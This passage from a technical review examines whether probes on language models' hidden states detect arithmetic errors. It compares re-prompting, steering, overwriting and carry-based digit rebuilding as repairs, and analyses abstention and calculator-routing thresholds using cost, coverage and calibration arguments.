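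They also computed a "critique vector", the average difference between hidden states from runs with and without a planted error. Adding it to the hidden states improved the models' detection of errors in other solutions by about 5%, and subtracting it made detection worse. This is causal evidence that hidden states affect checking. But the vector may represent only a general signal that the text contains a mistake, rather than the correct result.

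The models recovered from their own errors much less often than from planted ones. When no errors were planted, their working on the school word problems reached a wrong conclusion in about 4% to 18% of cases, and the final answer was right in only 5% to 11% of those. Part of the gap arises because a model's own errors tend to occur on problems it finds hard, while planted errors also affect problems it can easily solve.

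Tsui similarly found that models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors from their own earlier answers when those errors were presented as if a user had written them. Tsui treats this as a lower limit on how many of their own errors the models could have caught. It is unclear whether the models lacked the knowledge to correct the rest or failed to use it.

### Errors that the text does not admit

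Hidden states can contain signs of an error even when the written solution sounds confident. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters to predict whether a solution to a competition problem was wrong. The models' own confidence ratings averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

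For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC was 0.95 on new problems, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. After the first step of the solution, the probe reached 0.79, while a simple classifier that read the text of that step reached 0.59. The hidden state therefore contained information that the simple classifier did not find in the text, although a stronger classifier might have found more of it.

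The evidence is weaker for other models. On new problems, the probes for the other four models tested this way scored between 0.72 and 0.85. The probe for the 72-billion-parameter model scored 0.98, but only in cross-validation on the 100 problems that the researchers also used to choose the best layer. The probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.92 in the same kind of cross-validation, then 0.72 on new problems.

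Yuan and colleagues also compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, which controls for difficulty. In the four ordinary models they tested, wrong solutions had higher error scores on average, though the difference was small in the 14-billion-parameter model. In the one reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, right solutions had slightly higher error scores on average. This comparison included only 14 problems, so it can't show whether the reasoning model's signal reflects more than difficulty.

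Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects the model's reasoning but doesn't cause the errors. Removing it from the hidden states during generation raised accuracy by at most four percentage points. In a harsher test, they mixed in hidden states from correct solutions, and accuracy often fell sharply. That result is weaker evidence about the signal, because the mixing itself may have disrupted the model's text.

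Reasoning models also seem to make limited use of signs that an answer is right. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) probed six reasoning models each time they reached a possible answer in their working, to predict whether that answer was correct. The probes generally had an AUROC above 0.7, and a probe on a reasoning version of Llama 8B did much better than one on the ordinary version. When the researchers stopped the models as soon as the probe was confident, the working was up to 24% shorter with no loss of accuracy. The models had kept working after their hidden states already indicated that they had the right answer.

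These findings concern whole solutions, where a wrong plan can matter more than a wrong sum. They are consistent with the results from small models, which contain information about the correct result but make little use of it when checking their own work. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, found a similar gap when they used a probe to decide when a model should question its own reasoning. The probe's predictions were fairly reliable, but the extra questions were as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to fix a wrong one.

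## Using the signal to correct the answer

A model makes little use of the error signal in its hidden states, but the software running the model can act on it. The software can prompt the model to redo a step, push the hidden state towards a different digit, replace the digit with the one a probe predicts, or recompute it from the column sum and the carry. Prompting the model again repairs few errors. Replacing or recomputing the digit works better, though the gains are modest. In the best result on long sums, the share of entirely correct answers rose from 56.3% to 64.4%.

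### Asking the model to redo a step

Sun and colleagues tried this on 685 steps from Gemma 2 2B's solutions to word problems. Their detector was the single MLP at layer 25, which they had trained on bare sums to judge only the hundreds digit. When it flagged a step, the software added a short message after the model's equation and repeated the equation up to the equals sign, so the model had to write the result again. A step counted as correct only if the whole number was right.

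The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. The researchers tested five messages:

| What the message tells the model | Flagged errors corrected, out of 178 | Right steps kept, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| The step looks suspicious | 21 (11.8%) | 22 |
| The step looks incorrect | 21 (11.8%) | 22 |
| The calculation is incorrect | 18 (10.1%) | 22 |
| The step is definitely wrong | 16 (9.0%) | 21 |
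| "I made an error", with a plan to add step by step | 11 (6.2%) | 22 |

The last message did worst, perhaps because the equation followed it immediately and left the model no room to write out any steps.

False alarms did almost no harm here, which matters because they are common when errors are rare. But the sample is only 22 steps, so even if none of them changes, the true rate of damage could be as high as 13%.

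The repairs are also a smaller share of all errors than the table suggests, because the detector missed some errors. If it was about 85% accurate, as in the earlier transfer test, it would have missed around 80 wrong steps, and the 21 repairs would be about 8% of all errors. The trial scored single steps, so it doesn't show how many more word problems the model would have solved.

A different team, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, tested a similar idea on whole solutions. Llama 3.1 8B solved school word problems in numbered steps, and a classifier read its hidden states just before the final answer. When the classifier predicted a failure, which it did for 12.3% of the 1,319 test problems, the software inserted some text to make the model continue its reasoning. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

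| Inserted text | In every solution | Only in flagged solutions |
|---|---|---|
| "Step", the usual start of a new step | −1.6 | +0.9 |
| A promise to check step by step | −11.7 | +0.2 |
| A sentence starting with "Wait" | −30.5 | −0.7 |
| A sentence starting with "Hmm" | −36.0 | −0.6 |

The classifier helped mainly by limiting the harm that interruptions did. It flagged 90 wrong solutions and about 72 right ones. The best interruption text, "Step", fixed 26 of the wrong solutions but spoiled 14 of the right ones, about one in five, for a net gain of 12 problems. Reopening a whole solution seems riskier than asking for one sum again.

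### Why a warning doesn't supply the answer

A correctness probe only classifies a digit as right or wrong, so when it flags a digit, the correct one could be any of the nine others. Knowing how a model tends to fail narrows the choice. In long sums, most wrong digits are off by one, which usually leaves two candidates. In the two-digit products that Bolton and colleagues studied, Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits mostly had the right parity, which leaves four. There are far more candidates when the probe flags a whole three-digit result instead of a single digit.

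The model therefore has to find the right answer itself, using the same operands and the same weights. If the software always picks the most likely token, deleting the result and asking again with no other change would reproduce the mistake. The warning message changes the input, which may be enough to change the answer when the top candidates are nearly tied, but it adds no information about the operands or the carry.

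The wrong result also stays in the text, where the model can copy it. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model keeps attending to the stored hidden states of the wrong digits after the warning, but they didn't test this. One test would be to delete the wrong result, keep the warning, and see whether the model corrects more errors.

### Pushing the hidden state

The effect of steering depends on what the added vector represents.

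Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, asked seven models with up to 7 billion parameters 500 trivia questions. They pushed the hidden state just before the answer both ways along the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, at three strengths each way. Probes could predict errors to some extent, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73, but the push didn't correct any wrong answers in any model. This makes sense if the direction represents something like confidence, because raising a model's confidence doesn't supply a missing fact, such as who won a battle. An exact zero is still surprising, since even a random disturbance should occasionally correct an answer when the model is nearly undecided. The push may have been too weak or in the wrong place, and Roy and colleagues accept that a different intervention might work.

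Plus and minus signs are an easier case, because there are only two options. If a minus is wrong, a plus must be right. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* tested this on five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, which sometimes wrote one wrong sign in a long calculation and did the rest correctly. The researchers found a direction that represents "minus" and subtracted it in the late layers. These are the results for determinants of 4 × 4 matrices:

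| Model | Minus signs flipped in wrong solutions | Minus signs flipped in right solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 59% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 63% |
| Phi-4-14B | 3% | 1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28% | 42% |

The direction matters, since random pushes of the same size flipped only 1 sign in 923. But in four of the five models, pushing along it damaged right solutions more often than it changed wrong ones. The push removes minus signs whether or not they are correct, so it would be useful only when triggered by an accurate error detector. Even in Llama's wrong solutions, 9 of the 42 flips changed a sign that was already right.

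Success also varied a lot between models and tasks. On integrals, the push flipped 13 of 14 new cases in Llama but hardly any in Phi. Phi typically gave the sign it wrote a score 17.8 points above the alternative, and about 15 layers contributed to that lead, so changing a few of them made little difference. Replacing the hidden state before a wrong sign with an average from correct solutions repaired almost nothing, presumably because an average over many problems contains no information about the sign a particular problem needs.

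A third option is to steer the model towards the correct number. In the multiplication and division trials in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, this left most errors uncorrected, even with the true answer supplied and the best steering strength chosen for each layer. For future work, Bolton and colleagues propose steering that doesn't need the answer.

Sun, Dong and colleagues had some success correcting whole solutions without knowing the answer. They averaged the hidden states of correct solutions at each step and nudged the model back whenever its own states moved too far from that average. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems with six steps and from 67.7% to 75.4% on those with seven, but hardly changed on shorter ones. The method keeps the reasoning on a typical course but can't determine whether a particular sum should end in 4 or 5.

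### Rebuilding a digit from the column sum and the carry

Wen and colleagues developed a method specifically for long sums. It uses two probes on the last layer's hidden state and checks every digit before the software adds it to the answer:

1. The first probe reads r, the last digit of the column sum.
2. The second probe estimates the carry potential Φ.
3. The software lists every carry that is plausible given a tolerance δ. These are the whole numbers obtained by rounding down any value between Φ − δ and Φ + δ.
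4. If adding one of these carries to r gives the model's digit, ignoring any tens, the software keeps the digit.
5. Otherwise it overwrites the digit with (r + ⌊Φ⌋) mod 10, which uses the probes' best single estimate of the carry.

Consider a column that adds up to 18, with a true carry potential of 0.899. The right digit is 8, but the model writes 9. Suppose the probes read r = 8 and Φ = 0.85. With a tolerance of 0.1, the range runs from 0.75 to 0.95, so the only plausible carry is 0. That gives 8, so the software changes the 9 to an 8.

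Suppose the second probe reads 0.92 instead. The range is then 0.82 to 1.02, so carries of 0 and 1 are both plausible. A carry of 1 is consistent with the 9, so the error is not corrected. The tolerance therefore leaves some errors in place near the boundary between two carries, where most errors occur.

With zero tolerance, the software would have corrected this error too, but it would also replace some correct digits with wrong ones. If the true potential is 1.02, the model's 9 is correct. A probe reading of 0.98 is off by only 0.04 but implies a carry of 0, so the software would replace the 9 with an 8. The noisy quantization model predicts many such cases near whole numbers, which is why Wen and colleagues added the tolerance.

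The probes were trained on 8,000 sums and tuned on 1,000 more, and the method was tested on another 1,000. Both probes are small neural networks with two internal layers of 512 and 128 units.

### How the methods compare

Wen and colleagues compared their method with three others:

- Overwriting uses a probe of similar design that reads the true digit directly. The software replaces the model's digit with the probe's.
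- Steering uses a simpler probe to guess the true digit, then pushes the hidden state towards that digit.
- Re-prompting compares the model's digit with a probe's reading of the true digit. If they differ, it adds the message that the step looks incorrect and asks for the digit again.

The two 4-billion-parameter models added three ten-digit numbers, and Qwen3-8B added three twelve-digit numbers:

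| Model and method | Digits correct | Whole answers correct | Wrong digits repaired | Right digits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B**, no correction | 86.3% | 28.1% | – | – |
| Re-prompting | 79.9% | 26.1% | 0.08% | 99.98% |
| Steering | 88.3% | 28.2% | 30.6% | 97.0% |
| Overwriting | 89.1% | 30.0% | 31.7% | 97.7% |
| Rebuilding, tolerance 0 | 87.3% | 23.2% | 44.4% | 94.1% |
| Rebuilding, tolerance 0.05 | 88.9% | 29.0% | 35.5% | 96.8% |
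| Rebuilding, tolerance 0.1 | 89.6% | 32.4% | 30.5% | 98.1% |
| **Gemma 3 4B**, no correction | 72.9% | 31.7% | – | – |
| Re-prompting | 71.4% | 32.1% | 17.6% | 91.3% |
| Steering | 82.1% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 95.3% |
| Overwriting | 85.0% | 37.8% | 34.1% | 97.3% |
| Rebuilding, tolerance 0 | 85.9% | 34.7% | 40.5% | 96.4% |
| Rebuilding, tolerance 0.05 | 86.0% | 37.3% | 32.6% | 98.4% |
| Rebuilding, tolerance 0.1 | 84.9% | 35.8% | 27.3% | 99.0% |
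| **Qwen3-8B**, no correction | 93.3% | 56.3% | – | – |
| Re-prompting | 88.1% | 53.6% | 8.4% | 93.8% |
| Steering | 94.7% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 96.9% |
| Overwriting | 95.5% | 64.4% | 42.2% | 98.9% |
| Rebuilding, tolerance 0 | 91.9% | 43.9% | 44.4% | 96.9% |
| Rebuilding, tolerance 0.05 | 93.8% | 53.5% | 33.2% | 98.4% |
| Rebuilding, tolerance 0.1 | 94.6% | 57.1% | 26.4% | 99.3% |

For Qwen3-4B, rebuilding with a tolerance of 0.1 works best. It produces 43 more correct answers per 1,000 sums, but about two thirds of the answers are still wrong. Wen and colleagues also tried tolerances from 0 to 0.2 in steps of 0.01, and 0.12 was best, with 33.0% of answers correct. They seem to have used the same test sums for this search, since the results at zero tolerance are identical, so the 33.0% is probably slightly too high.

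On the other two models, plain overwriting gets more whole answers right. The difference is negligible for Gemma but is 73 sums in 1,000 for Qwen3-8B. So splitting the digit into a column sum and a carry has no general advantage. A single probe that reads the true digit is simpler and has no tolerance to set.

Re-prompting did much worse in Wen and colleagues' trial than in Sun and colleagues', where it almost never made a correct step wrong. Sun and colleagues let Gemma 2 finish writing a short result and then redo the whole number, whereas Wen and colleagues interrupted their models in the middle of a long number and asked for a single digit.

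The re-prompting figures for Qwen3-4B also don't add up. If a method keeps a share k of the right digits and repairs a share r of the wrong ones, and a share p of the digits was right to begin with, the new accuracy should be

p · k + (1 − p) · r

For Qwen3-4B this gives 86.3%, but the reported accuracy is 79.9%. Accuracy can't fall by six points if the method keeps 99.98% of the right digits. The same formula matches the re-prompting results for Qwen3-8B exactly and for Gemma to within 0.1 points. If the method kept about 92.6% of the right digits, that would fit the reported accuracy and be close to the figures for the other two models, so the 99.98% may be a mistake. The inserted messages may instead have caused errors in later digits, which the published rate may not include.

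Some of Gemma's other results are instead higher than the formula predicts. With a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives 79.5%, but the reported accuracy is 84.9%. This may be because one wrong digit often leads to more, so repairing the first could also prevent several later errors that the repair rate doesn't include.

### Why repairing more digits can spoil more answers

With zero tolerance, the method repairs the largest share of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits, yet it gets fewer whole answers right than the model does without any correction. The reason is that the model writes about six right digits for every wrong one, so a small rate of damage affects many digits. Out of 1,000 digits, about 863 are right and 137 are wrong. The published rates imply these changes:

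| Tolerance | Wrong digits repaired | Right digits spoiled | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 | 51 | 23.2% |
| 0.05 | 49 | 28 | 29.0% |
| 0.1 | 42 | 16 | 32.4% |

Going from a tolerance of 0.1 to zero repairs another 19 digits but spoils another 35.

Even at zero tolerance, the method fixes slightly more digits than it breaks, so digit accuracy still rises. Whole-answer accuracy falls because a single wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. If the method broke digits independently in ten-digit answers, 54% of the correct answers would stay correct at zero tolerance, compared with 83% at a tolerance of 0.1. Fixing a digit raises whole-answer accuracy less than breaking one lowers it, because a wrong answer from Qwen3-4B contains about two wrong digits on average, and the method must fix all of them to make the answer correct.

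Whether correction helps depends on how often the model makes mistakes. Gemma gets 27% of its digits wrong, and zero tolerance raises its whole-answer accuracy from 31.7% to 34.7%. Qwen3-8B gets only 7% wrong, and the same setting lowers its whole-answer accuracy from 56.3% to 43.9%. The more accurate the model, the less readily a corrector should change its output. Gemma 2 gets about 1% of three-digit sums wrong, so a method that spoiled 2% of its right answers would do more harm than good even if it repaired every wrong one.

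### Whether the model retains the right answer

The method repairs between 26% and 44% of the wrong digits, depending on the model and the tolerance. Wen and colleagues take these repairs as confirmation that the model "retains correct latent information" when it writes a wrong digit. This is true of some errors at most, since more than half of the wrong digits stay wrong.

A repair rate in this range also doesn't require the model to have computed the right digit. About 93% of Qwen3-4B's errors at the fifth digit are off by one. With a perfect detector, tossing a coin to decide whether to add or subtract 1 would repair about 46% of all errors at that digit. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the actual method has to find the errors with an imperfect detector. But it shows how many repairs can come from knowing the usual pattern of errors.

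The results by type of error don't clearly support the claim either. At the fifth digit, the method fixed 96 of 657 off-by-one errors (15%) and 12 of 48 others (25%). Because 89% of the repaired errors were off by one, Wen and colleagues conclude that the method mainly targets mistakes at the border between two carries. However, 93% of all errors were off by one, so the method repaired these less often than the rest. The tolerance may be responsible, because it accepts a neighbouring digit whenever the carry is near such a border. The method also fixed only 15% of all errors at this digit, half its overall rate for Qwen3-4B, and Wen and colleagues don't explain the difference.

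A more basic problem with treating the repairs as causal evidence is that the method changes the written digit, not the computation that produced it. A calculator that overwrote every digit would also repair all the errors, but that would not be evidence that the model had computed the right answers. The repairs do show that the last hidden state often contains enough information for a trained probe to find the right digit. The probe may still have to do the last step of the calculation itself, as the earlier comparison with true carries suggested.

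Wen and colleagues' method differs less from overwriting than they suggest. They say that overwriting depends on outside supervision, while their method relies on the model's "own internal coherence". But they trained the column-sum probe on true column sums and the carry probe on true carry potentials, so both learned from correct arithmetic, just as the overwriting probe did.

Every correction method tested on sums needs a probe trained on known answers. These are easy to generate for addition, since a few lines of code can produce millions of examples, but the same code could also solve new sums directly. The probes don't need the answer to a new problem, and Sun and colleagues showed that a detector trained on bare sums also works inside word problems. Wen and colleagues tested their probes only on the kind of sum used in training, so it isn't clear whether a corrector for ten-digit numbers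 would work on twenty-digit ones.

### Longer sums and multiplication

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have used hidden states to correct sums longer than the twelve-digit ones above, or to correct long multiplication without being given the answer.

The rebuilding method would be hard to adapt to multiplication. Carries in multiplication are much larger, so the carry probe would have to distinguish many more values. The tolerance also relies on errors clustering where the carry potential is close to a whole number, but Bolton and colleagues found no such clusters in the products they tested. Overwriting needs only a probe that can read the true digit when the model is about to write a wrong one. Such a probe looks hard to build for Llama 3.2 3B, because the probes in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* usually couldn't find the true product in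 these cases.

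## Using the signal to abstain or call a calculator

A probe can be useful even if it can't find the right digit, because it only has to separate doubtful answers from safe ones. When an error looks likely, the software can withhold the answer or send the sum to a calculator. On short sums, calling the calculator only for doubtful answers could be worthwhile if each call takes a fair amount of time or compute. On long numbers, it's usually better to call the calculator every time, and there is very little evidence about how well relying on a probe would work instead.

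### Coverage, risk and cost

Abstention needs a threshold. The probe estimates the chance p that an answer is wrong, and the software withholds the answer if p is above the threshold. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage = answers given / all problems

risk = wrong answers given / answers given

Lowering the threshold reduces coverage and usually risk. A system can reach very low risk by refusing almost every question, so its risk is hard to interpret without knowing its coverage.

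The best threshold depends on what each outcome costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs W, a refusal R and a calculator call C. Giving the model's answer costs pW on average, so the software should do so only if

p < min(R, C) / W

Suppose the penalty is 100 for a wrong answer (W), 10 for a refusal and 1 for a calculator call (C). The software should then call the calculator whenever p, the probability that the model's answer is wrong, is above 1%. It should never refuse, because a call has a lower penalty. Without a calculator, it should refuse when p is above 10%. A calculator call can also fail, for example if the model miscopies the result. If this happens with probability e, the threshold for a call rises to C/W + e.

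### When errors are rare

Take Gemma's three-digit sums from Sun and colleagues again, with 1.04% of answers wrong and a detector that is right 95% of the time on both right and wrong answers. For 100,000 sums, this gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 988 | 52 |
| Right answers | 4,948 | 94,012 |

Only about 17% of the flagged answers are wrong. But withholding all of them would still work well, because the model would answer 94% of the problems and get 0.055% of those wrong, about one nineteenth of the original error rate.

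Whether the detector is worth using depends on the price of a call. The next table gives the total cost of three policies, measured in calculator calls and assuming that the calculator is always right:

| Cost of one wrong answer | Never call | Call when flagged | Always call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 calls | 5,200 | 6,196 | 100,000 |
| 100 calls | 104,000 | 11,136 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 calls | 10,400,000 | 525,936 | 100,000 |

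Using the detector is the best option when avoiding one wrong answer is worth between about 6 and 1,800 calculator calls. Below that range, the unnecessary calls from false alarms outweigh the benefit of the errors prevented. Above it, calling the calculator for every sum is better because the detector misses 52 errors.

### When answers are long

Checking each digit separately causes a different problem. Three ten-digit numbers usually add up to an eleven-digit answer. Suppose a detector clears each right digit 82% of the time, in line with the correctness probe of Wen and colleagues, and its mistakes are independent. A fully correct answer then passes every check with a probability of

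0.82¹¹ ≈ 11%

A detector that accepted 95% of correct digits would accept only 57% of correct answers. To accept 90% of correct answers, it would have to accept about 99% of correct digits.

Qwen3-4B gets 28% of these sums entirely right. If the detector also caught 82% of wrong digits, and each wrong answer contained two of them, the software would answer only about 4% of the sums, and 11% of those answers would be wrong. If each wrong answer contained one wrong digit, the software would answer 5% of the sums, and 36% of those answers would be wrong.

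It's better to combine the scores and set one threshold for the whole answer. If pᵢ is the chance that digit i is wrong when all earlier digits are right, then

P(answer wrong) ≈ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₁)

An eleven-digit answer with a 20% risk of error at one digit and 1% at each of the other ten has about a 28% chance of containing an error. So does an eleven-digit answer with a 3% risk at every digit. A rule that flagged any digit with a risk above 10% would stop only the first answer.

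### Scores from balanced data

These calculations need real probabilities, and a probe trained on balanced data doesn't provide them. It has learned from a set in which half the answers are wrong, so its scores are far too high for ordinary use. If errors normally occur at a rate π, the correction is

natural odds = balanced odds × π / (1 − π)

For Gemma's sums, a score of 95% corresponds to a real error probability of only 17%, and the real probability reaches 50% at a score of 99%. Software that used the uncorrected scores would call the calculator or refuse far too often. Reported results also depend on how common errors are. In Sun and colleagues' correction trial, 89% of the flags were real errors, but about half of the steps were wrong.

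The formula assumes that the right and wrong answers in the balanced set are otherwise typical. Sun and colleagues also balanced the digits, so theirs are not. A safer approach is to set the threshold on a random sample of ordinary sums, which has to be large when errors are rare. If a sample of m answers contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the risk is

1 − 0.05^(1/m)

With 20 answers, the limit is 14%. To show that the risk is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 answers without an error.

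Refusing to answer whenever this kind of test fails doesn't guarantee a low risk either. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that is wrong 40% of the time, with a target error rate of 20%. About once in 27,000 attempts, a sample of 20 answers will contain no errors, and the model can then pass the test by luck. The system almost never answers, but it is still wrong 40% of the time when it does.

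### Steering with the option to hold back

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, present a method called MERA, short for mechanistic error reduction with abstention. Here abstention means leaving the hidden state alone, and the model still answers. A linear probe w · h estimates the model's error, defined as 1 minus the probability it gives to the correct label. If the estimate is above a threshold α, the method adds the smallest vector that brings it down to α:

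v = ((α − w · h) / |w|²) · w

If the estimate is at or below α, v is zero. The steering strength therefore grows with the predicted error, instead of being fixed as in ordinary steering.

The researchers try K values of α on N calibration examples. They accept a value only if it raises accuracy by more than

b = √(ln(2K/δ) / 2N)

If no threshold passes, they don't steer the model. The method guarantees with a probability of at least 1 − δ that an accepted threshold brings a real improvement, provided that future examples come from the same source as the calibration examples. With their settings (K = 10, N = 250, δ = 0.01), accuracy has to rise by more than 12.3 percentage points for a threshold to pass. Even this may be too lenient, because the formula assumes that each example's score lies between 0 and 1, while a change in accuracy can be −1, 0 or 1. Allowing for the wider range would double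 the required gain.

Steering for arithmetic would rarely pass such a test. Gemma gets only about 1% of three-digit sums wrong, so even a method that corrected every error would need more than 35,000 calibration sums to pass. Long sums leave more room for improvement, but with 1,000 calibration sums a method would have to gain 6.2 points. Of the corrections that Wen and colleagues tested, only overwriting on Qwen3-8B gained more than that.

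Hedström and colleagues didn't test arithmetic. The closest tasks they tested were multiple-choice exam questions at high-school and professional level, where MERA left accuracy unchanged in 19 of 24 combinations of question set, model and scoring method, improved it in three and very slightly reduced it in two. The gains were much larger on some simpler tasks, but these may not reflect corrections of individual mistakes. One Qwen model went from 11% to about 89% accuracy at recognising spam messages, but about 86% of the messages belong to the same class, so making the model always give that label would score about as well. The same shortcut wouldn't work for arithmetic because sums don't share a default answer.

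*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B's hidden states towards low confidence, which raised its abstention rate to 66.5%, and towards high confidence, which lowered it to 7.0%. This fits the finding that question-only probes give low scores to questions that models answer with "I don't know".

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) combines a probe with this kind of steering. On trivia questions, three models abstained on an extra 17% to 29% of their uncertain errors when the researchers steered only the cases that the probe flagged. Steering every case gained 12 to 25 percentage points with the same downside. The method turned few confident errors into abstentions. The probe was also no better at telling uncertain errors from confident ones than the entropy of the first token's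 probabilities. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread and can be computed without access to hidden states.

### Deciding when to call a tool

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of routing to a calculator. Its main benchmark has 15 kinds of task, including arithmetic, factual questions and code. The calculator tasks come in three levels, with numbers from 2 to 40, 80 to 900, and a billion to a trillion.

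The researchers first ran each model without tools and marked a task as needing a tool if the model failed it. They then trained a logistic probe on the hidden states from every layer at the last token of the prompt. Across six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the probe predicted whether a task needed a tool with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96.

To act on the prediction, the software starts the model's reply with a sentence saying either that it needs a tool or that it can solve the task directly. For Qwen3-4B, raising the threshold saved calls but cost accuracy:

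| Threshold | Calls per task | Correct answers | Extra errors per call saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | 0.94 | 89.2% | – |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 91.1% | – |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 90.4% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 88.5% | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 84.8% | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 74.7% | 0.62 |

A threshold of 0.3 is better than having no probe, since it gives more correct answers with fewer calls. The last column shows when raising the threshold further is worthwhile. Moving from 0.3 to 0.5, for example, makes sense only if a call is more than 11% as bad as a wrong answer. That may be true of a slow web search, but a calculator call is usually much less of a burden, which favours a threshold of 0.1 or lower.

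At about 0.76 calls per task, the probe also did better than asking the model whether it could solve the task without a tool, which gave 87.1% correct answers. But in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 69.7% at a threshold of 0.5, even though the probe's AUROC was 0.93. The model often ignored the inserted sentence.

The results combine all 15 kinds of task, so they don't show how well the probe works for arithmetic. The length of the numbers alone would separate the three levels of calculator task, and none of the comparisons uses only the text of the task. Sun, Liu and colleagues did train a second probe just to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. At a threshold of 0.7, it led to 82.2% correct answers, compared with 84.8% for the original probe, and slightly more calls. They accept that this doesn't rule out the possibility that the original probe relies on surface signs of difficulty.

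A text-only baseline can be strong. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), an encoder given only the user's request identified the right tool about as well as a reading of the model's hidden state did.

These probes run before the model starts its answer. *Chain-of-Tools* (2025) instead uses a small trained network to score the hidden state before every answer token, and attempts a tool call when the score is high enough. Checking at every token would suit calculations that first arise in the middle of a solution.

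### Simpler policies

A calculator is usually the better choice for a plain sum. A computer can add two ten-digit numbers in one instruction, while a linear probe on Qwen3-4B needs 2,560 multiplications to judge a single digit. The main overhead of a calculator call is the text the model has to write and the wait for the result. Software that recognises the sum in the prompt can avoid most of this overhead by doing the calculation itself.

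If calculator calls are expensive, a simple alternative is to have the model answer only when the numbers are short. In Mohsenvand's test, Qwen3.5-27B got 55% of sums with 10, 100 and 300 digits wrong. Answering only the ten-digit sums would lower the error rate on answered sums to 10%, but the model would answer only 33% of the sums. The samples are small, but this rule doesn't require a probe or access to the model's weights.

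Unlike length, the carry potential can distinguish between sums of the same size. But it makes little sense as a way to save calculator calls, because the software has to add up the columns to compute it, and by then it has almost finished the sum.

A probe could still help where software can't easily find the calculation, such as in ordinary prose. But Sun and colleagues' best detector was only 72% accurate there. If 5.9% of the results were wrong, as in Gemma's written equations, it would flag about 31% of all results, and only one in seven of those would be wrong. The model would also have to pass the right numbers to the calculator. A probe could also help in a system without any tools, where the model can only give a doubtful answer or refuse.

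There is little direct evidence on long numbers. Wen and colleagues' score of 82.4% comes from one model, at one digit position, on balanced data. They tested correction on numbers of up to twelve digits but didn't test abstention, so their results don't include coverage or risk. Sun, Liu and colleagues' hardest calculator tasks use numbers of similar length, but there are no separate scores for those tasks, so they don't add direct evidence.

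To test the probe directly, researchers could give a model random sums of many lengths and measure the risk at each level of coverage. They could then compare the combined probe scores with the model's token probabilities, the length of the numbers and the number of close carries. Even if the probe performed best, using it would save money only where the errors it missed cost less than the calculator calls it avoided.
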